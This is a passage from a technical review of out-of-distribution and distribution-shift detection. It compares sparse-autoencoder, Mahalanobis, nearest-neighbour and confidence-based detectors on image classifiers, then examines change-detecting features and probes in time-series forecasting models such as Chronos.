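SAID's advantage on Textures probably comes from its use of earlier layers. When Karmacharya and colleagues scored each layer separately, Textures and ImageNet-C (ImageNet photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions) were easiest to detect before the last layer. NINCO's unfamiliar objects were easiest to detect at the last layer, as was ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes. The best layer therefore does not depend only on whether a shift is covariate or semantic. Adding the earlier layers raised SAID's AUROC on every dataset, and SAID had the best average on covariate shift with both networks.

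Raw activations from earlier layers also carry much of this information. Adding those layers improved a nearest-neighbour detector even more than it improved SAID, although the nearest-neighbour detector started from a lower level. Relative Mahalanobis distance sometimes performed worse with the added layers.

Before SAID, Guglielmo and Masana (2025) computed an energy score from the raw activations of every layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 (*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*). Early layers were good at detecting corrupted images, and later ones tended to be better at detecting new classes. If one could always pick the best hidden layer for each dataset, AUROC would be higher than with the output's energy score, rising from 91.2 to 96.0 on far-OOD data and from 87.6 to 90.3 on near-OOD data.

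That choice requires knowing the anomalies in advance and whether high or low energy signals them, because some of the best layers gave unfamiliar images lower energy than normal ones. When Guglielmo and Masana combined the energies of all layers without this knowledge, all three of their methods did worse than the output alone. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), which covers detectors that need no training on the task, also found small and inconsistent gains from single intermediate layers, but combining several layers steadily lowered the false positive rate of CLIP models.

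SAID takes a simple average over layers, which avoids having to choose among them. This may work better than averaging energies because cosines have the same scale and direction at every layer. But raw activations also have cosines with their class means, and Karmacharya and colleagues do not report how well that score would do on the same four layers. The closest method they tested is SHE, which multiplies the raw last activation by the mean activation of the predicted class. SHE averaged 88.9 on the ViT and 87.5 on the ResNet-50, 3.5 and 2.1 points below SAID. Because SAID also uses extra layers and cosines, the gap is at best an upper limit on what sparsity adds.

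SAID's settings also suggest that strong sparsity is not essential. The detector improved with more active features, levelling off at around 448. For the later layers of the ViT, SAID uses 384 active features, half the activation's 768 dimensions.

### Comparing the shape of a class's code

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026), published in April, three months before SAID, describes a detector that uses only the last layer. Its autoencoder for the ViT-B/16 has 7,680 entries, of which 128 are active for any one image. The paper reports that an unfamiliar image usually activates the leading features of its predicted class, but more weakly and more evenly than a real member of that class does. For example, iNaturalist images that the network labelled "plant pot" activated the features of that class and hardly any of those for "rosehip".

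Their score measures the evenness. It takes the 15% of entries that are most active on average for the predicted class, and rescales both the image's values and the class averages so that each set adds up to one. Calling the results P and Q, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

s = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

The score is zero if the two profiles have the same shape. If a class's profile over three features is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and an image activates all three equally, the score is 0.24.

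On the five benchmark sets, this detector averaged an FPR95 of 41.0%, better than the 43.4% of relative Mahalanobis distance, but its AUROC was slightly worse (87.3 against 87.6). Mahalanobis++ again did better on both measures, averaging 39.5% and 88.7 in the same paper.

Oh and colleagues also tried cosine similarity on their sparse codes, the measure that worked best in SAID, and the AUROC fell to 81.4. SHE, which makes a similar comparison on raw activations, scored 85.9 on the same network and images. The two measures treat the length of the activation differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity, but the result does not support the idea that sparse codes work better for detection at the last layer.

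### Sixteen directions per class

In a later paper, Shin and Kim stopped scoring the sparse codes because, they said, the active features vary too much from image to image. Their added signal, PLUS, uses an autoencoder only to choose directions in activation space. Their ViT autoencoder allows 32 active features, and two images of the same class shared about five of them on average. This is an overlap of about 0.09, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number active in either image.

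For each class, PLUS finds the 16 features with the highest average activation on training images and takes their columns of the decoder. It turns these columns into 16 perpendicular directions of length one, which form a matrix Q_c. Projecting an activation onto them gives 16 numbers, u = Q_cᵀ(h − b), where h has been divided by its length and b is the decoder's constant. The signal is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the predicted class:

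z = (u − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (u − μ_c)

PLUS gives each class its own covariance matrix Σ_c, unlike the detectors that share one matrix among all classes. A few hundred images are enough to estimate each Σ_c, because a covariance matrix for 16 numbers has only 136 distinct entries. PLUS then uses only normal images to put z and an existing detector's score on a common scale, and adds half of z to the score. The autoencoder does not run in deployment, and computing z adds at most 0.2% to the time a typical network needs for one image.

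Shin and Kim added this signal to 18 detectors on seven networks, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. Weak detectors gained the most. With the ViT-B/16, energy rose from 62.4 to 73.3, but Mahalanobis++ only from 79.9 to 81.1. The signal also improved all 714 pairs of existing detectors tested, so the benefit goes beyond what averaging two scores usually gives. But at the threshold that passes 95% of normal images, the best combination for each of the three main networks still accepts 61% to 63% of near-OOD images, compared with 63% to 66% without the added signal.

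Far-OOD results improved in 321 of 378 cases, and no loss exceeded 1.8 points. Many of the losses were on Textures, where half of the 18 detectors got worse on both the ViT-B/16 and the Swin-T. A close-up of a texture contains no object and deviates little along the directions that matter for the predicted class. SAID also made its largest gain over Mahalanobis++ on Textures, by reading earlier layers, which PLUS does not use.

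The researchers also replaced the SAE directions with other directions but kept a separate covariance matrix for each class. The table gives the near-OOD AUROC with Mahalanobis++ as the base detector. PCA stands for principal component analysis.

| Source of the 16 directions | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | Mean of seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mahalanobis++ alone) | 79.9 | 74.7 | 78.9 | 77.8 |
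| Most active SAE features of the class | 81.2 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 79.7 |
| PCA on each class | 81.6 | 76.7 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| PCA on all classes together | 80.1 | 77.0 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Randomly chosen SAE features | 79.3 | 74.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 |
| Random directions | 79.6 | 74.5 | 78.5 | 77.7 |

Random directions and random SAE features add nothing, so the choice of directions matters. But PCA on each class matches the autoencoder on average and beats it on five of the seven networks. Even a single set of PCA directions for all classes gives nearly three quarters of the gain. The separate covariance matrices matter too. Keeping the SAE directions but going back to one shared matrix lowered the ResNet-50's score from 78.2 to 74.8, almost where it started.

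The gain on near-OOD images therefore comes mainly from modelling how each class varies along a few well-chosen directions, and the gain on textures and corrupted images comes from reading earlier layers. None of the three detectors shows a clear benefit from sparsity itself. Shin and Kim argue more modestly that the autoencoder is consistent across networks. On its worst network it falls 0.9 points short of the best set of directions, compared with 1.9 points for per-class PCA on its worst network. An operator with one fixed classifier could try both and keep the better one.

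### Can the features name the shift?

Sparse features might still be useful if they could help an operator identify what had changed. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a short label for each feature, based on the training images that activated it most strongly. The model then judged whether the labels of the most active features fitted each image in a set of 200 familiar images, 200 with semantic shift and 200 with covariate shift. The labels fitted familiar images more often than either kind of shifted image, and the difference was larger in later layers.

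This shows that the labels carry some information, but it is a weak test of diagnosis. The same model wrote and judged the labels, with instructions to reject only clear mismatches. A mismatch also doesn't identify what changed. If a chest X-ray activates a feature labelled "fence", the operator learns that the network's features don't describe the image well, which the operator could already suspect from the alarm. Oh and colleagues did not examine what their individual features meant, and Shin and Kim explicitly do not claim that theirs have meanings a person would recognise.

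The features also depend on the random seed that sets the autoencoder's starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. For the language model Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features in one run had a close match in the other. Top-k autoencoders, the type used in all three image detectors, depended more on the seed than an older type that penalises feature activity instead of capping it. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), top-k dictionaries trained on the vision model DINOv2 also varied with the seed, with a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries.

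A monitor's score may stay more stable than its labels when the autoencoder is retrained. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth reappeared in almost none. These rare features had little effect on the reconstruction, and together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though they divided it differently. This is encouraging for a score like PLUS, which depends on the space its directions span and not on any single direction. The evidence is indirect, though, because the shared region has an effective size of about 60% of the activation's dimensions, while PLUS uses 16 directions per class.

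A convincing label doesn't prove that a feature is real, either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labelling could still produce descriptions that scored well, even though few of the features reappeared with another seed.

An operator who wants to use such labels should therefore save the autoencoder, leave it unchanged until the model changes, and check each important label against images where the answer is known. Images of the same class also share few features, so two ordinary photographs of trucks would produce mostly different lists. A change in one photograph's list means little, but a feature that becomes more common across thousands of images could be worth investigating. For a change the operator can foresee, such as fog, a linear probe trained on labelled examples is more dependable.

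## Why do these detectors miss some shifts?

Someone has to anticipate a shift, such as fog, to build a probe for it. A detector fitted only to normal data avoids this requirement, but it can respond only to differences that the network's features capture. Li and colleagues, whose three-class network could not tell dogs from cats, argue that this is a flaw in the whole approach, not in any particular formula. Distance scores measure how unusual an input's activations are, and confidence scores measure how certain its label is. Neither tests whether the input comes from another distribution, so both can miss shifted inputs and flag ordinary ones.

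### Features that coincide

If new and ordinary inputs produce the same activations, no score computed from those activations can tell them apart. The dog example doesn't establish such complete overlap, because the paper shows overlap only in the two directions along which the activations vary most. Some of the other 510 directions might have separated the animals. Li and colleagues ran a more careful test on two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each of three OOD datasets, they trained a linear classifier to tell a network's activations on ImageNet images from its activations on the OOD images. They called this classifier an oracle because it learns from examples of the anomalies it has to detect. On harder datasets, it still made errors on new activations. These datasets included ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues built from photographs of objects outside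 ImageNet's thousand classes.

Li and colleagues treat one minus the oracle's AUROC as irreducible error. This error shrinks only slowly as networks grow. It was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for ViT-G/14, a very large transformer trained on internet images with the DINOv2 method.

This figure may not be irreducible. The oracle draws one flat boundary through the last activation, and a curved boundary, or a separate one for each predicted class, might do better. Earlier layers may also keep information that the last one discards, as the gains from intermediate layers suggest. *Catalyst* (2026), like *DAVIS*, improves existing scores with channel statistics that averaging discards. But a layer that keeps more information about the input also keeps more that is unrelated to the shift, and the detector then has to find the relevant difference.

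### Directions nobody can choose in advance

Directions that a shift doesn't affect make it harder to detect because they add noise to the distance. Suppose an activation has 512 independent, normally distributed numbers with a variance of one, and a shift moves one of them by three standard deviations. Scoring inputs by the squared deviation of that number alone gives an AUROC of 0.97. Summing the squared deviations of that number and 31 others lowers the AUROC to about 0.76, and summing all 512 lowers it to about 0.58.

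To measure this effect in real networks, Li and colleagues applied PCA to ImageNet and OOD activations together. They kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC for Mahalanobis distance. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only normal data. They did little better than plain Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse, with the transformers on ImageNet-OOD.

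The directions that best detect one kind of anomaly can worsen detection of another. With a ViT-S/16, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. This agrees with Lee and Kang's finding that fitted monitors lose accuracy on anomalies from a new source.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, explains the difficulty with a short proof. If a shift moves the average activation by Δ and leaves the covariance Σ unchanged, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis distance fitted to normal data depends on Δ only through

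‖Σ^(−1/2) Δ‖

The score depends on the length of the shift Δ after rescaling, not on its direction. An oracle has examples of shifted inputs, so it can focus on the direction of Δ, but a detector fitted only to normal data can't learn that direction.

Normal data do contain some clues about how to measure distance. Müller and Hein's normalisation helped fairly consistently across 44 ImageNet models without using any OOD images. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, made the amount of normalisation adjustable by replacing each activation h with h/‖h‖^β, where a β of 0 changes nothing and a β of 1 is full normalisation. They chose β for each model from two properties of its normal activations: how many directions the activations vary along locally, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. The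 chosen value usually worked better than either 0 or 1.

This only partly answers Li and colleagues, because β changes the lengths of activations but not their directions. Janiak and colleagues also found that the directions carrying the OOD signal differ between models. Some models needed only a few high-variance directions, while one vision transformer did best with mainly low-variance ones.

### Covariance collapse and hubness

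Low-variance directions are a particular problem for the Mahalanobis distance. Training on a narrow dataset can cause covariance collapse, where the activations vary mainly along very few directions and their variance in most others is close to zero. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, using ResNet-50 classifiers with 2,048-dimensional activations. In a colon tissue classifier, the variance was spread over the equivalent of about five directions, or roughly one per class.

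The Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation along each principal direction by the variance in that direction, so small deviations count heavily where the variance is tiny. A deviation of 0.03 along a direction with a variance of 0.0001 adds 0.03²/0.0001 = 9 to the squared distance, as much as a shift of three standard deviations in any other direction. If the estimated variance is slightly too small, the detector will flag noise as a shift. A common safeguard adds a constant to every variance before inverting the matrix. With a constant of 0.01, the same deviation adds only about 0.09, so the detector ignores the noise but also misses real shifts of that size along that direction.

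The right compromise depends on the network and the shift. When Li and colleagues gradually moved the covariance matrix of a ResNet-50's activations towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. In Balachandran's experiments, a similar adjustment raised AUROC in most cases, by up to 0.08, and lowered it in a minority. The adjustment would probably also hurt detection with the transformer that depended on low-variance directions.

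Nearest-neighbour scores avoid the covariance matrix but can suffer from hubness. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) defines hubness by how often each point appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. In high dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appear very often, while many never appear. Uneven density causes hubness, and collecting more samples does not remove it.

The same geometry can make a strange input look normal. Suppose each ordinary activation is a vector of 1,000 independent, normally distributed numbers with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Nearly all of these vectors have a squared length close to 1,000, and any two are almost perpendicular, so the squared distance between them is about 2,000. An input whose activation is all zeros is unlike any of them, but its squared distance to each is only about 1,000, so a nearest-neighbour score ranks it as more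 normal than the normal data. Normalising lengths prevents this error, but Salvy and colleagues found that it does not eliminate hubness in real embeddings. They were studying how to evaluate image generators, so they did not measure how many anomalies hubness hides in practice.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, attribute the failure of a nearest-neighbour detector on a ViT-B/16 to hubness. The detector's AUROC was 77.8 when it compared new images with all of ImageNet's training images, 37.0 with a tenth of them and 44.8 with a hundredth. Neither hubness alone nor thin coverage convincingly explains these results, because more data should not fix hubness, and the detector did worse with a tenth of the images than with a hundredth. An operator who stores fewer activations to save memory should therefore test the detector with the exact set it will use.

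### Misleading confidence

Confidence scores miss shifted inputs whose features coincide with those of familiar inputs, since the logits depend only on the last activation. A low score can also reflect an ambiguous label rather than a shifted input. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, and a classifier reasonably spreads its probability across their labels. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

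Detectors can miss a shift when a new input happens to have the features of a known class. When a small network trained on cars and trucks was shown dogs, it classified them as trucks, about as confidently as it did real trucks. Larger networks do this too. ImageNet classifiers' confidence scores were close to chance at distinguishing the striped patterns in the Textures dataset from normal images. Across 14 ImageNet models and three out-of-distribution datasets, detectors using maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of the out-of-distribution images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal ones.

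Combining confidence with distance helps when the two fail on different inputs. Li and colleagues found no consistent benefit from ViM or from a simple sum of the two kinds of score. *CORE* divides the activation before scoring it. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, the part of h that does not affect that class's logit is

r = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The detector takes r, the part of the activation that doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, compares its direction with the average for that class, and adds the result to the energy score. Over five combinations of network and dataset, its AUROC averaged 84.9, compared with 83.6 for Mahalanobis++ and 80.6 for energy alone, so r contains useful information. But when a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 was given the closely related images of CIFAR-10, adding this comparison lowered the AUROC from 79.2 to 77.4.

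### Remedies that leave the problem in place

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. It adds other images to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for those images. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the added images. The training also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed the known classes under changed conditions.

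Adding an "anything else" class has a similar limit. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class. It failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods treat disagreement among plausible models as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that models agree more as they are fitted to more normal data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment, which modelled uncertainty only in the final layer, detection got worse as the training set grew. This result is weaker evidence against ensembles of separately trained networks, which could still disagree on unfamiliar inputs even after unlimited normal data made them agree on normal ones. Such an ensemble would miss a shift only if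 all its networks lacked the features to detect it, which is likely when they share a task and a dataset.

Larger models and broader training help, partly because the training data may already include the inputs treated as anomalies. For each of the 12 models that Li and colleagues compared on ImageNet-OOD, the best of six detectors did worse than the oracle. Choosing the directions with OOD data recovered much of the difference, so scale had not solved the problem of choosing them without it.

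A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of an input under the training distribution. Whether x came from a different distribution depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), and p(x | OOD) is unknown, so low p(x) alone is an unreliable signal. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data in which normal values centre on 0 and shifted ones on 2, both with a variance of one. A correct model of the normal data flags values far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, flags all large values and has an AUROC of 0.92, but it does better only because the shift is to the right. If the shifted values centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model's would still be 0.86.

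Large generative models can also miss shifts. A diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructed noisy images from the Textures dataset, which it had never trained on, so its reconstruction error gave little warning. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the likelihood ratio as the principled score, but computing it still requires some assumption about what the anomalies look like.

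### Invariance and detection

Operators usually want a classifier to give the same answer in fog as in sunshine. Designers build in some of this invariance by using convolutional layers, which respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears, and by training on randomly cropped and recoloured images, which makes the network less sensitive to framing and colour. Li and colleagues point out that using the network's predictions to detect such changes works against this design. As a network gets better at handling fog, fog affects its confidence less, which makes the fog harder to detect from its predictions.

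The conflict is severe when all the training images are of one kind, or domain. Every image in a colon-tissue dataset comes from a microscope, so features that identify microscope images do not help to separate the classes. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove that a representation learned from such data contains no information about the domain if it keeps only what the labels require. They then tested real networks on narrow datasets, such as satellite pictures, food and tissue samples, withholding a third of the classes from training. The table gives the average FPR95, in per cent, on ten datasets for the withheld classes and for images from other domains, such as digits, scenery and chest X-rays.

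| Detector | Withheld classes | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of the trained ResNet-50 | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance in the trained ResNet-50 | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours in the trained ResNet-50 | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2, not retrained | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 as a filter, then nearest neighbours in the ResNet-50 | 64.3 | 2.5 |

Real networks do not compress as completely as the proof assumes. The Mahalanobis distance rejected 84% of images from other domains, which would be impossible if the activations had lost all trace of the domain, though confidence did much worse. Still, training on a narrow dataset removes information. Retraining DINOv2 itself on these datasets raised its nearest-neighbour FPR95 on other domains from 0.9% to 25.4%.

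Using the original DINOv2 as a first filter almost eliminates these errors. However, it requires running a second network, which loses much of the efficiency of reusing the model's own features. In this setup, the filter also rejects about 1% of normal images. The withheld classes remain about as hard to detect as before.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* restores some of the missing information to the classifier itself. During training, the classifier also learns to predict the part of DINOv2's activation that does not separate the classes. With a ResNet-50, this lowered the FPR95 on other domains by 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 for nearest neighbours, without reducing classification accuracy. A network can therefore represent a change in its input without changing its predicted label. This makes the conflict less serious for activation monitors than for confidence scores,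 but the extra training task has to be planned before training, which an operator who receives a finished model cannot do.

### How much of the argument survives

Balachandran accepted Li and colleagues' argument and measured how much it matters in 19 settings with images, text and scanned documents. Balachandran took the AUROC of a linear classifier trained on both normal and OOD examples and subtracted the AUROC of the best detector fitted to normal data. The gap was 0.001 when a CIFAR-10 network was given photographs of house numbers, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near-OOD data. It reached 0.29 when a text classifier was given messages from a withheld newsgroup about Mac hardware. These figures are approximate because the linear classifier used a 77-number summary of how the activation changes when parts of the network are switched off, while most detectors used the activation itself.

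One apparent miss in the same study was an error in the test. A detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on office memos, far below chance. The network's training data and the detector's reference data both included memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both datasets and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

Li and colleagues call using supervised classifiers to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data fundamentally flawed, which is too sweeping for far-OOD data. There, the gap can be close to zero, and the best detectors on ImageNet reach AUROCs of 93 to 96. A distance score can work well in these cases because the anomalies differ greatly from normal data. The argument is much stronger for new classes that resemble the old ones. Normalisation, extra layers and larger models all reduce the errors, but none identifies the relevant direction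 without examples of the anomaly.

Some operators may not need to detect novelty, because they care only about errors. The usual tests measure error detection poorly because, as *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) notes, they assume that the classifier labels every accepted normal input correctly. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs drawn from image captions. A threshold on its confidence scores that accepted 95% of normal pairs also accepted at least 95% of the caption pairs, so the scores were useless for detecting novelty at that threshold. But the caption pairs use the same three labels as BART's training data. If BART still labels them correctly, an operator who cares only about errors would want the monitor to accept them.

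## Can a feature that detects regime changes serve as a shift monitor?

A forecasting network has to represent change, because a jump in a series usually affects what comes next. Researchers have found features in such networks that respond when the level or volatility of the input changes. If an operator raised an alarm whenever one of these features fired (had an activation above zero), the alarm might not indicate distribution shift, because the feature responds to changes within the stretch of data the network is reading, and such changes may be common in the training data.

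### "Level shift" features in Chronos

Chronos-T5-Large is a forecasting model with 710 million parameters. It is called a time-series foundation model because its training covered many kinds of series, so it can forecast a new one without further training. It takes a window of recent values, rescales them, assigns each to one of 4,096 bins and processes the bins much as a language model processes words. An encoder with 24 layers, or blocks, processes the window, and a decoder with 24 more produces the forecast.

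Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained top-k SAEs at six points in this model: encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, decoder blocks 11 and 23, and the step in decoder block 11 that takes in the encoder's output. Each SAE has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Mishra then ran the model on synthetic series with known properties, such as trends, seasonal patterns and level shifts, and correlated each feature's activation with each property. Mishra labeled each feature with the property it correlated with most strongly, or left it unlabeled if every correlation was weak.

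Only 17% of the features received a label. Block 11, in the middle of the encoder, had 1,024 features labelled "level shift up" and only 45 labelled "seasonality". Mishra describes this block as a hub for detecting change.

The labels may be unreliable, though. Fewer than ten features at block 11 are labelled "level shift down", and trend labels are similarly lopsided, with 220 features labelled as upward and 16 as downward. Many of these features may therefore respond to high values late in the window, whether or not a jump produced those values. An operator who built an alarm on them would need to check that it also responds to drops. In the study, 25.8% of features at block 11 are labelled but only 23.3% are counted as active, so some labelled features apparently never fired on the data used to measure activity.

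### What the ablations show

Mishra tested whether the model uses these features by ablation, which here means removing a feature and measuring the effect on forecast error. To remove a feature, Mishra set its entry in the sparse code to zero, decoded the code and put the result back into the model in place of the original activation. The error metric was CRPS, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred; lower is better. The test data came from ETT, a benchmark of electricity transformer readings.

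All 392 single-feature ablations across three encoder blocks increased the error. The largest increase was 38.61, for one feature at block 11. Removing 64 features one after another at that block raised the error from 2.61 to 25.32. The same procedure at block 23 lowered it from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra concludes that every tested feature is causally relevant and that detecting abrupt change is central to the model's forecasts.

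The procedure weakens this conclusion because an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly. Putting its output into the model changes the forecast even when no feature is missing. If the comparison is with the untouched model, the increase for feature j has two parts:

ΔCRPS_j = [CRPS(rebuilt) − CRPS(untouched)] + [CRPS(rebuilt without j) − CRPS(rebuilt)]

Only the second bracket depends on feature j. The first is the same for every feature in a block, so if it is large enough, every ablation will appear harmful.

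A larger run at block 23 fits this explanation well. Removing any one of 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet removing all 200 together changed the error from 3.59 to 3.58. If each feature contributed 2.37, removing them all should have raised the error a lot. The near-constant increase seems to come from using the SAE at all.

Reconstruction error can't explain the results at block 11, where the increases ranged widely around a median of 1.26. Some features there probably matter. But the largest increase from removing one feature, 38.61, exceeds the total error after removing 64, which was 25.32. Both tests chose features by the same ranking, so the 64 probably included the feature with the largest effect, and removing the other 63 with it reduced the error. This could happen if features partly cancel each other, because removing only one would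 leave the other's effect at full strength. Random variation may also contribute, since each forecast used only four samples. In either case, a feature's effect when removed alone is a poor measure of how much the model depends on it.

In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) used a cleaner comparison on PatchTST, another forecasting transformer. They measured each ablation against the complete SAE reconstruction, which removes the first bracket. They also paired each feature that followed a visible pattern, such as a steep slope, with a control feature that fired about as often but followed the pattern less closely. For features shared by all variables, removing the pattern feature moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as far as removing the control. For features specific to one variable, the ratio was 3.0 on one dataset but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two. Liu and Xie picked these examples for their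 strong correlations and used 12 windows per feature, so the figures show that some pattern features affect forecasts, not that most do.

### Reading change with linear probes

Linear probes can also read out changes of a known kind. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, trained probes at every layer of Chronos and MOMENT, another foundation model. The probes estimated properties of synthetic series, such as the size of a jump or the time at which the variance changed. Accuracy levelled off by about the second layer for most patterns, including level shifts, but kept improving in later layers for variance shifts. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT on every pattern.

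According to the paper's abstract, the probes do worse on series that combine patterns. This would be a serious problem for a monitor, since real data often contain a trend, a seasonal pattern and a jump together. The results section gives no error figures for such series. It instead describes a test in which the activation for a combined series pointed in almost the same direction as the sum of the activations for its parts, except when the series combined a jump with a mixture of sine waves. This is weak evidence that the probes would still work on combined series, because activations that share a large common component would pass the test anyway.

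*Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models* (Choi, Shook and Dubrawski, 2026) compares linear probes on a model's activations with linear classifiers that use summary statistics. Both were trained to tell whether a generated window of 128 values contained a change in mean, a change in variance, a trend or no change. The summary statistics included the window's mean, range and quantiles, and some classifiers also used measures of its dynamics, such as its slope and autocorrelation. The table gives the macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the four classes. Guessing scores about 0.25.

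| Input to the classifier | Strong change | Moderate change | Weak change | Weak change, 512 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 activations | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| MOMENT activations | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Summary statistics | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Summary statistics and dynamics | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Simple statistics are enough to detect strong changes. Chronos-2 is better at detecting weaker ones, most clearly in long windows. But every change in mean or variance in this test happened at the midpoint of the window, and none of the statistics compares the first half with the second. A standard changepoint test makes that comparison, so it might remove much of Chronos-2's advantage.

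### A change in the window and a shift from the training data

All these experiments measure whether activations reveal a change within one window. A shift monitor must instead detect when the windows no longer resemble the training or reference data. Choi and colleagues note that recent work often equates changing statistics within a series with distribution shift.

Suppose a forecasting model is trained on household electricity use, which jumps every evening, and its level-shift feature works perfectly. The operator then applies the model to households and, without realising it, to a factory whose load oscillates in a way no household's does.

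| Window | Change in the window? | Familiar series? | Feature | Result for a shift monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household in the evening | Yes | Yes | Fires | False alarm |
| Household overnight | No | Yes | Silent | Correct |
| Factory as its machines start | Yes | No | Fires | Correct, but only because of the jump |
| Factory running steadily | No | No | Silent | Missed shift |

The feature responds only to whether the window contains a change, so it correctly indicates whether the distribution has shifted in only two of the four cases. False alarms could be very common, because training tends to produce features for properties that help with many training examples, and a strong level-shift feature therefore suggests that level shifts are ordinary in the training data.

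Rescaling creates another blind spot. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, examined two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, that standardise their input. Chronos-2 subtracts the window's mean m and divides by its standard deviation s, makes its forecast on this scale, and then reverses the operation. For any forecaster f that works this way, and any a > 0 and b, it follows that

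f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

because m becomes am + b and s becomes as, so the standardised window doesn't change. Suppose a sensor's readings average 100 and vary by about 5, and after a change they follow the same pattern around 1,000 and vary by about 50. While the change lies inside the window, the network receives a visible jump. Once the window contains only new readings, the network receives the same numbers as before the change. Its activations are then identical too, and no activation monitor can detect the new regime.

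The forecasts, however, are as accurate as before relative to the size of the readings. Missing the change therefore matters mainly to an operator who wants to know about it for reasons other than forecast accuracy, such as finding a faulty sensor. That operator can monitor m and s directly, since the model already computes them. Chronos-T5 also rescales its windows, so a lasting change of scale should disappear from its activations too.

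Some shifts raise a model's error before any change appears in its input window. Bishi and colleagues tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM on traffic counts from 716 road sensors. Average error was 29% higher at weekends than on weekdays for Chronos-2 and 8% higher for TimesFM. Almost all of Chronos-2's increase came on Saturdays, when its error was 67% higher, compared with 2% on Sundays. Its window covers 512 readings at 15-minute intervals, or a little over five days, so on a Saturday morning it contains almost only weekday traffic. By Sunday it includes Saturday's traffic. This probably explains part of the difference between the two days, and it means a change-detecting feature would tend to fire after the worst errors.

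The researchers also measured how far the raw traffic counts had shifted, using three standard distances between distributions. The weekend was the mildest of the dataset's three shifts by all three measures. The largest distance was between rush hour and the rest of the day, yet the models' errors fell by about a third on that shift. The calendar would have been a better warning sign than any of these distances. When the researchers used Chronos-2 on weekdays and a simple historical average at weekends, the weekend error fell from 26.1 to 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes.

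### Monitoring how often the feature fires

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) notes that evidence for a distribution shift has to come from many samples. A single firing of the feature is therefore weak evidence, but a lasting change in its firing rate could be informative. An operator could record the rate on reference data and then test whether the rate in deployment differs from it.

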